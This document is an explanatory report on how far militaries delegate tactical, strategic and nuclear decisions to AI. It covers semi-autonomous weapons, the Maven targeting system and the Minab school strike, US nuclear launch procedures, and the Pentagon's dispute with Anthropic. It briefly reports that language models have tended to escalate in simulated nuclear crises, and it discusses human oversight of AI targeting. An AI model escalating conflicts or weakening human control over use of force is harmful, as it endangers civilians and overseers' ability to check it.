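# Delegating Military Decisions to AI: Battlefield Autonomy versus Strategic and Nuclear Command

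## Levels of military decision and ways of delegating them

Delegating a military decision means giving a subordinate or a machine the authority to make it without further approval. Armies have always delegated decisions to junior officers because a general cannot be present at every skirmish. In recent decades, they have also begun to delegate to machines. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have widened the range of tasks a machine could take on, from finding a vehicle in drone video to ranking options for a head of government.

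The debate over how far to delegate military decisions to AI often groups very different cases together. A missile that finds its own target on a battlefield and a computer that orders nuclear retaliation both count as "military AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics and regulators should name the particular system and its use, because an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. Making these distinctions requires some vocabulary, most of it American because much of the public detail on these decisions comes from the United States.

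### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

In a hypothetical war, two nuclear-armed states, North and South, are fighting over an island that lies between them. Three Northern landing craft approach the beach, and the captain of a Southern missile battery has to choose which one to hit and when. This is a tactical decision, one about how to fight a particular engagement. The general in charge of the South's forces around the island has to choose between a month of blockade and landing his own troops. Soldiers call this the operational level, which *Levels of War*, an undated US Army lesson, ties to planning and conducting campaigns. The South's president is deciding whether to bomb ports on the Northern mainland. This is a strategic decision, one about whether to start, widen or end a war, or to use nuclear weapons.

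On this definition, a decision to use any nuclear weapon is strategic, however small the warhead. This applies even to the short-range battlefield weapons that military writers call "tactical".

*Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, from the same Army lesson, treats the levels as a spectrum with no precise line between them. An NDU Press article (2016) notes that US doctrine even has a "theater-strategic" level in the overlap. A decision meant to be tactical can also have strategic effects. Suppose the captain fires at a radar that the North also uses to watch for nuclear missiles. The North's leaders may then mistake the shot for the start of a nuclear attack. Real forces have similar overlaps. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, points out that the US military certified its AEHF communications satellites for nuclear orders but uses them mainly for conventional traffic.

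### Carrying out a decision, advising on it, and making it

A machine can take part in a decision in three ways, which people often conflate in public debate. One is to carry the decision out. When the captain picks the leading landing craft and the missile steers itself there, the missile carries out his choice without choosing whom to attack.

AI can also advise, through decision support software that sorts information, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decision. Wood and colleagues write that armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s, first as hand-built decision trees and more recently as models trained on large amounts of data. They place the software in what officers call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In the first two stages, it turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation. In the third, it can generate and rank possible courses of action.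 One of their examples, MetaConstellation from the US company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. According to Palantir, users can set rules for automatic alerts and ask it questions in plain language.

The machine can also make the decision. If the battery's software ranks the three landing craft and then fires at the one it ranked first, no person has chosen the target, even though a person switched the battery on.

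The line between advice and decision is the hardest to maintain in practice. A captain who has ten seconds to decide and has accepted the software's first choice forty times in a row still has the authority to refuse, but may no longer be exercising judgement. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny automation bias, and Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to decision support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence in front of them. Leaders who do not know this would be delegating part of their judgement without deciding to.

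### The loop, and semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Writers on autonomy usually sort systems by the person's role in this loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each action, as when the software marks a landing craft and waits for the captain's command. A person *on* the loop can stop an action under way, as when the battery starts its firing sequence and the captain may cancel it. A person *out of* the loop has no part in the action, as when the captain switches the battery on and leaves it to operate alone.

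Weapons are classified in a similar way. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense gives its own definitions in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override. Under this definition, a weapon with a person on the loop is therefore still autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse these categories.

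According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. The weapon's sophistication has little to do with its category. A sophisticated missile that plans a route around air defences to reach a ship an officer chose is semi-autonomous, while a crude drone that circles an area and dives on the first radar signal it detects is autonomous.

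Contrary to what many people believe about US policy, the directive on autonomous weapons did not require a human in the loop for every weapon before its 2023 revision. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which examined the directive shortly before that revision, found that the phrase never appeared and that autonomous weapons were legal, subject to a demanding review by senior officials. The Department of Defense's revised text says weapons should be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How much judgement is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports.

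These labels do not measure how much control a person actually has. If the battery fires two seconds after it finds a target, the captain is on the loop but has almost no chance to cancel.

### How a nuclear launch decision runs

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the sensors, links, people and procedures that warn a state's leaders of nuclear attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. The American system has about 250 components, which the armed services added piece by piece over decades. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its governing rule as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order to launch, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. Each half of the rule makes the other harder to meet, because a lock that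 prevents unauthorized use can also delay authorized use.

Only the president can order a launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the steps in the most urgent case, when missiles are already on their way. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch for intercontinental missiles.

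Assessment starts before the radars detect anything. Warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces, tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is real. The system compares two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls "dual phenomenology". A fault in one kind of sensor should therefore not cause a false warning from the other. Knight-Boyle notes, though, that a president under pressure might decide to launch before the radars had confirmed anything.

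If the warning still seems credible after checking, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and finally the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once. The head of STRATCOM would probably brief the president on a book of prepared strike plans, and planners can adapt a small strike at short notice. The president may ignore all advice, and can also wait for the missiles to land before responding.

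To give an order, the president first proves his or her identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews check the codes in the message against codes from a locked safe.

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The crews enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. Each crew's turn counts as a vote, and two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would fly even if three crews refused. Land-based missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall either kind after launch.

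If the president wants to respond before the attacking missiles land, the whole sequence has to fit within their flight time. The Congressional Research Service puts that time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half as long from a submarine near the coast. It cites analysts' estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

Machines are already used at each of these steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes their role in detection and assessment. The other entries in the table are based on Knight-Boyle and Hays.

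| Step | What a machine does today |
|---|---|
| Detection | Rule-based software identifies a launch and its path and passes the finding to people to validate |
| Assessment | Software merges sensor data; NORAD's Pathfinder combines more than 300 sensors in one picture |
| Conference | Secure networks connect the participants, while people brief the options |
| Order | Communication systems carry the encrypted order to the forces by several routes |
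| Authentication | A code machine generates the president's daily code; launch crews compare the codes in the order |
| Launch | Launch computers target the missiles according to the plan number that the crew enters |

A machine does not decide whether to launch in any of these rows. The first two rows matter most for what follows, because the president cannot see the attack directly and must judge it from information that software has helped to assemble.

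Analysts disagree about whether to call any of this AI. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Shanahan, writing in the same month, finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include fixed rules and narrow statistical tools, while Shanahan seems to have newer and less predictable systems in mind. Still, a system like Pathfinder is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that AI has no place in nuclear warning.

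Only some nuclear decisions have to be made quickly. Knight-Boyle borrows a distinction from the political scientist Peter Feaver between cases where the military wakes up the president and cases where the president wakes up the military. In the second kind, a president considers using nuclear weapons when no missiles are in the air, and leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, as Shanahan points out.

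### First strikes, second strikes and orders given in advance

A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a nuclear exchange, especially one meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation after such an attack, and it is secure if no first strike could prevent it. Submarines provide the most survivable second strike because they can hide, but Hays notes that getting orders to them in wartime is a persistent difficulty.

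Missile silos and capital cities cannot be hidden from an attacker. One response is launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before any warhead has exploded. Hays distinguishes it from launch under attack, which waits for the first detonations, and from riding out the attack, which may mean waiting until it is over. (Some writers use "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning as defined here.) The United States is deliberately unclear about which option it would choose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, critics of launch on warning say that deciding within minutes invites miscalculation, while defenders of the present posture reply that the country has forces that could survive an attack and that nothing obliges a president to launch.

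Another danger is decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership or cuts it off from its forces, so that intact weapons go unused because no order arrives. The United States keeps airborne command posts in case this happens, including aircraft that can launch land-based missiles if the underground control centres are disabled. A state can also try to ensure retaliation with a dead-hand system, which passes on launch authority or launches by itself after decapitation. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter.

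The older remedy, pre-delegation, gives lower-level human commanders authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory, and in 1959 he approved wider instructions for certain commanders who faced a major attack and had no time or means to reach him. Knight-Boyle describes how uneasy this made officials. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy, whom he advised, that a commander who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 went further and called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson had them revised after every senior adviser at a meeting recommended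 it.

The United States appears to have ended its last formal pre-delegation in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made pre-delegation easier to give up. Britain still relies on something similar. Each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions in case all communication is lost.

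These arrangements are the nearest human precedent for handing a nuclear decision to a machine. In both cases a leader sets the conditions beforehand and is absent when they seem to have been met. But a commander with advance authority could still doubt a report or wait another hour, whereas a machine would hold back only if its designers had provided for it. The decisions in this section range from the captain's choice of landing craft to the president's choice of a nuclear strike. Which of them, if any, may a machine make, and under what conditions?

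## What armed forces already delegate: semi-autonomous weapons and the coordination of units

Armed forces have delegated some tactical decisions to machines for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles can all, under set conditions, select and engage targets without a person approving each shot. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate such weapons, called autonomy in lethal systems "a half-century-old reality" in April 2026. These older systems follow fixed if-then rules, so an engineer can work out afterwards why one fired. Newer software learns from examples, and armed forces want to use it in places far more confusing than the sky above a ship.

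### Why commanders delegate

The oldest argument for delegation is speed. A cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres to a ship in about seven seconds. A sailor who has to notice it, judge it hostile and press a button may need all of that time. Officers make a similar argument about headquarters, where the side that completes the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) first can act while its opponent is still working out what has happened.

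Radio jamming is another argument for autonomy. A remotely controlled drone is useless once the enemy cuts its link, unless it can continue on its own. ARI considers this the strongest case for removing the person from the immediate decision, although without the link nobody can correct a mistake.

Modern sensors also produce more data than people can examine. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video, because its analysts could not watch all of it. Another reason to delegate is the safety of a force's own troops. A 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, listed fewer soldiers "in harm's way" among the benefits of autonomy.

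According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth has also made an argument about cost, comparing cheap drones to the English longbows that beat a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415. Cheap drones are hard to use in large numbers if each needs its own pilot.

These arguments justify different amounts of delegation. The seven seconds are a reason to let a machine shoot at missiles, but not to let it choose among buildings, since a building stays in place long enough for a person to decide.

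### An air defence weapon in automatic mode

Suppose the South has a frigate off the disputed island, with a gun like the Phalanx. Before switching it to automatic, the crew define a threat, roughly as any object within a certain range that is closing on the ship above a certain speed. They also choose the directions in which the gun may fire and how long it stays on. The gun's radar then searches the sky while its computer compares each object's speed and course with the settings. When an object fits, the gun turns and fires. The radar tracks both the target and the stream of shells, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. A sailor can stop the gun by taking it out of automatic mode, though there is little time when a missile is seconds away.

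The crew decide in advance what kind of object the gun should shoot down and where, and the machine decides whether a particular object is of that kind. This is usually easy on the open sea, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed and height of a missile.

Identifying targets automatically is much harder in a sky full of friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly did not get through. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

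Both batteries had human crews. The Defense Science Board's review of the Patriot's performance found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board thought this design made sense against a heavy missile attack, but the Army used it in Iraq, where Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even software that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

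### A drone that has lost its link

Suppose next that a Southern soldier launches a small attack drone, flies it by video towards a Northern truck and marks the truck on the screen. From then on, the drone's computer compares each new image with the one before and steers to keep the truck in the centre of its view. This is called terminal guidance, and it lets the drone continue its dive if a Northern jammer cuts the link over the last few hundred metres.

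The soldier has chosen the individual target, and with it the place and time of the attack. The drone only finds its way to the truck and tracks it in the image. The soldier can turn the drone away until the link is lost, after which nobody can stop it. Even then, the drone is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way, and according to Just Security, their operators gave up control only for the final dive.

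Some drones also search for their targets. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their signals and destroys them. Its users choose the type of target in advance but not the individual radar, so it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

The war in Ukraine has produced examples of both kinds. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with 117 quadcopters, by President Zelensky's count. Just Security reports that operators chose the final targets on their screens, while software on each drone could identify and prioritize targets and keep the drone on course after it lost the radio signal. In February 2025, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. That description comes from Ukrainian intelligence and deserves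 some caution.

Such claims are hard for outsiders to settle. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this. The wreckage can look much the same whether a person chose the target before the drone lost its link or the drone selected the target itself.

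People who build these drones do not always want more autonomy. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose semi-autonomous drones are in use at the front. He says automatic targeting protects against jamming but captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

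### Software that assigns targets and tasks

Coordination software works across many weapons at once. Suppose the Southern general has forty drones in the air and the North has twenty-five vehicles scattered along the coast. His staff set the area, the hours, the types of vehicle to attack and the places that are off limits, and they rank the targets by importance. The software merges the drones' reports so that a truck seen by three drones counts once. It then compares each drone's position, remaining battery and warhead with each target and proposes pairings. When a drone crashes or a vehicle drives off, the software works out new pairings.

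Software that pairs drones with targets is decision support if an officer approves each pairing. If the drones attack as soon as they are paired, the software is making tactical decisions, and the group as a whole acts as an autonomous weapon. Military writers call such a group a swarm when its members adjust to one another without separate instructions. The officer can cancel one task or the whole plan, as long as the drones can still receive the message.

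The American company Anduril sells software of this kind, called Lattice, which lets its Altius drones track targets and hunt in groups under a single operator. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that the Altius is capable of full autonomy but is reportedly being run as a semi-autonomous weapon. The Altius therefore counts as semi-autonomous partly because of how armies choose to use it, and an army could change that choice without buying a new drone.

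The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, does similar work for a whole campaign. Palantir built it under a $1.3 billion contract. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts plans for strikes. Military Times reports that the system also contains Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, which helps rank targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

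The United States used Maven when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the software generated hundreds of sets of coordinates and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate gives an idea of the workload but not of the time spent on each target, because staff presumably checked many in parallel and had prepared some before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

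Their checking mattered because the software makes many mistakes. Military Times reports, based on Pentagon data, that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of that war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said in March that at least 168 people had been killed, more than 100 of them under 12. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths.

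The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of the base. A wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence records still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

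AI's role is less clear. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalize targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools to look for inconsistencies in target records, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

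Other accounts differ on the role AI played. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says, citing Bloomberg, that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 23 October, so outsiders could not check these accounts.

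Public evidence indicates that an outdated record led to the strike and that the military was using Maven to help plan the campaign. Unnamed officials say that staff trusted the system too much. No available reporting establishes that software chose the school by itself.

Speed is a much weaker argument for delegation in a case like the Minab attack than in the defense of a frigate, which has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The building in Minab was not moving, and the time pressure came from the attackers' own timetable.

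### The American rules and their pending revision

The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which took effect in January 2023, exempts semi-autonomous weapons from special review. As long as an operator can intervene, it also exempts weapons like the frigate's gun, which defend ships, bases or vehicles against objects such as missiles when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle.

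Most other autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

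A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley would be autonomous.

The Department of Defense's stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to eliminate them. It notes that a force could reach the lowest possible risk only by never firing.

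Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 revision clarified the review process by adding a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but set no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the department to restrict its use of waivers and objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. The directive also excludes cyber weapons and mines.

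In June, President Trump ordered an update, due in early September, and a review every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force.

A new edition of the Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, approved without announcement in April 2026, suggests where policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a chapter on the future saying that forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of war and the progress of adversaries. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The second claim can be true only if "AI" excludes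 older rule-based weapons such as the Phalanx.

Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes it as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations, though a new command of this kind needs legislation from Congress.

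None of this shows that the United States fields offensive weapons that choose their own targets. Just Security found no reports that it does and no official denial.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, came into open conflict over who sets these limits. Anthropic asked for contract terms barring its models from use in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) recounts.

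The Pentagon argues that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officers under them, not suppliers, answer for the use of force. It also argues that an army cannot depend on a tool that its maker might withdraw in the middle of a war. The White House made this general policy in June, when it told national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on.

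Anthropic was asking for protection that existing policy does not provide. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that have passed review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. A contract would have bound both parties until they agreed to change it. ARI also argues for caution on technical grounds, because systems that learn from examples can fail without warning in conditions unlike their training, and nobody can fully trace how they reach a result.

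Anthropic has so far lost the main legal contest over its blacklisting by the Pentagon. C4ISRNET reported around the start of October that a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting.

The restriction on autonomous weapons would probably not have kept Claude out of the Iran campaign. Maven proposes targets and people approve them, so under the Pentagon's definitions it is decision support, not an autonomous weapon.

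### Limits on targets and damage, and where critics think they fail

Defenders of tactical delegation can accept mistakes by machines because a commander has limited in advance what the weapon may attack, crews learn from frequent use, and a single error usually does limited damage. Critics doubt that these limits hold in practice.

Restricting a weapon to certain targets works only if the machine can recognize them. ARI gives the example of software trained on aerial images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany because the landscapes look different. It might still report its findings with full confidence. An enemy can also cause such errors by tampering with training data or changing the appearance of objects.

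Even a well-defined target can change while the weapon is on its way. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. It is also uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones hit an unlawful one.

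An advantage of delegating tactical decisions is that armed forces can learn from using the systems. A gun crew can fire at practice targets hundreds of times, and a drone unit that attacks every day soon learns what its software misidentifies. But someone has to notice the errors and pass the information on, which does not always happen. The Patriot system shot down the F/A-18 ten days after it shot down the Tornado, and the warning about the school in Minab sat in a separate system for years.

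The Pentagon does not seem well organized to collect this kind of information. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems once in service. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. The office that helps teach the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

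The limit on damage is strongest for a single small weapon. If a drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, it may kill the people inside, but it cannot destroy a town. Minab shows that an error with a larger missile can be far worse. Software that serves a whole campaign also changes the arithmetic. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a force that strikes ten targets a month will make about one such mistake in ten months. At the pace of the first day in Iran, the same error rate would produce ten in a day. A fault in shared software can also repeat the same mistake in every unit that uses it. (Clashes between two sides' autonomous systems could add to the damage, a danger that belongs with the question of escalation.)

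A human supervisor is supposed to catch what these limits miss. ARI argues that supervisors end up rubber-stamping decisions that come too fast, partly because of automation bias. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defensive systems and waivers for commanders. It also wants suppliers to document a system's known failures and suitable uses before they win a contract.

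Five seconds might be enough to call off a drone heading for the wrong truck, but finding out that the compound in Minab had become a school required someone to compare the database with recent satellite images, which takes longer. Reviewers have to catch errors of that kind before the target goes on the list.

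## The view that strategic and nuclear decisions must stay with people

Many officials and analysts argue that people must make any decision to start a war or use nuclear weapons, however capable machines become. Armed forces can tolerate some mistakes by a drone or a ship's gun because they survive them and can learn from them, but these officials and analysts argue that the same reasoning doesn't apply to starting a war or using nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some version of the principle that people must keep decisions about using nuclear weapons.

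### How strategic decisions differ from tactical ones

In the war over the island, military decisions range from the captain's choice of a landing craft to the president's choice about nuclear weapons.

| | Captain chooses a landing craft | President decides on a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Political purpose | Superiors have set the goal | The goal itself is in dispute |
| Reversibility | The battery can cease fire and the war can stay limited | Nobody can recall a launched missile |
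| Damage from one error | Usually one vessel and its crew | A city or more, and probably retaliation |
| Past cases to learn from | Many engagements and practice firings | No nuclear exchange has ever taken place |
| Enemy's gain from deception | One craft reaches the beach | The South fails to retaliate, or attacks by mistake |
| Accountability | Superiors can question and dismiss the captain | Voters or rivals can remove the president, if the state survives |

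The captain's orders are to stop the landing, and engineers can score software on that task because each craft either reaches the beach or doesn't. The president has to decide whether the island is worth a nuclear war and how many deaths would be too many. People in the South could agree on every fact and still disagree on those questions, so engineers have no correct answer to train a machine on. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) expects this to remain true however far the technology advances, because the use of nuclear weapons will always be a political matter.

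A decision to launch is also final, whereas a president who waits can still launch later, provided that the weapons and someone with authority over them survive. This favours a decision-maker who is slow and inclined to doubt, unless waiting would mean losing the ability to retaliate. The argument for exceptions therefore concentrates on that case.

The damage a mistaken nuclear launch would cause is a reason to give the decision to whichever makes fewer mistakes, a president or a machine. But nobody could show that the machine makes fewer. Suppose gun crews test their software on 300 practice targets and it identifies every one correctly. They could then be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 1 percent, as long as real targets resemble the practice ones. If a nuclear warning system had judged ten real crises correctly, the same method would show only that its error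 rate was below about 26 percent, assuming the eleventh crisis resembled the first ten.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts in many countries share this worry about data. Because there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from, developers would have to rely on large language models, which learn mostly from general text and have tended to escalate in several simulated crises. Developers can invent more crises for training, but these will include only the surprises they thought of.

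An enemy has far more to gain from deception in a nuclear crisis than on the battlefield, and the victim may get no chance to adjust. A drone crew whose software attacks a plywood tank, by contrast, usually finds out within days and adjusts. In a nuclear crisis, the North might tamper with the South's warning data to hide a real attack. A third party might fake an attack to set the two against each other, a danger that Su and colleagues say Chinese and American experts have discussed in their talks on cyber risks. Singer says engineers have found it very hard to build AI systems that withstand deliberate manipulation of their inputs.

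Someone also has to answer for the decision. A machine can't be removed from office or punished by a court, and a president who let it decide could blame it afterwards. Even if a nuclear war might leave no courts or voters, accountability can restrain a leader beforehand, because people tend to hesitate over a decision that will be theirs alone. This argument is weaker for a dictator who answers to nobody at home.

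An AI system that resisted manipulation and performed well in demanding tests would weaken the objections about deception and past cases, but not those about political purpose or accountability, because these concern who has the right to decide. People who want to keep nuclear decisions in human hands may therefore disagree about whether any evidence could change their minds.

### Singer's argument that no leader would hand over the decision

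Singer, a strategist at the US think tank New America, considers the fear of machines launching nuclear weapons misplaced, mainly because national leaders trust their own judgement. They wouldn't let an AI system choose a Supreme Court justice, he argues, so they would hardly let it decide on a nuclear war. He also expects that an elected leader who proposed giving AI that decision would face a public outcry and probably lose office. He cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

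He believes authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

Singer also argues that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear targeting. In the first four weeks of the Iran war, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Software helped them track targets, which were often moving or hidden, and judge whether each strike had worked. Nuclear planners, by contrast, mostly choose large targets in advance and don't expect to keep tracking targets and assessing strikes for weeks. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

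This claim about need is doubtful. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM, the US nuclear command, called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, quoted the remark in July in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was describing analysis, not launch decisions, so he didn't contradict Singer directly. But STRATCOM evidently finds plenty of uses for AI in the work surrounding those decisions.

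Some nuclear targets also move. Countries put missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy can't find them, and hunting for them is the kind of search that Singer says armed forces want AI for. The Chinese requests are weak evidence too, since requests for a secret nuclear project would probably not be published.

A commenter on Singer's article expected leaders to consult an AI that knew more than any human, at least as one adviser among many. Singer answers that no leader would blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. That may be true, but it doesn't address Shanahan's worry about leaders who do not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive.

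### Arrangements for after a leader's death

Singer's point about power has a larger gap, because a leader who arranges for retaliation after their own death gives up no power while alive. The same reader raised this objection, citing the Soviet dead-hand system Perimeter, and doubted that second strikes would always stay free of automation.

Leaders have made such arrangements repeatedly. Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and British prime ministers write letters of last resort. These leaders gave authority to people, not machines, but their decisions show that someone who loves power can still decide in advance what should happen when they are gone.

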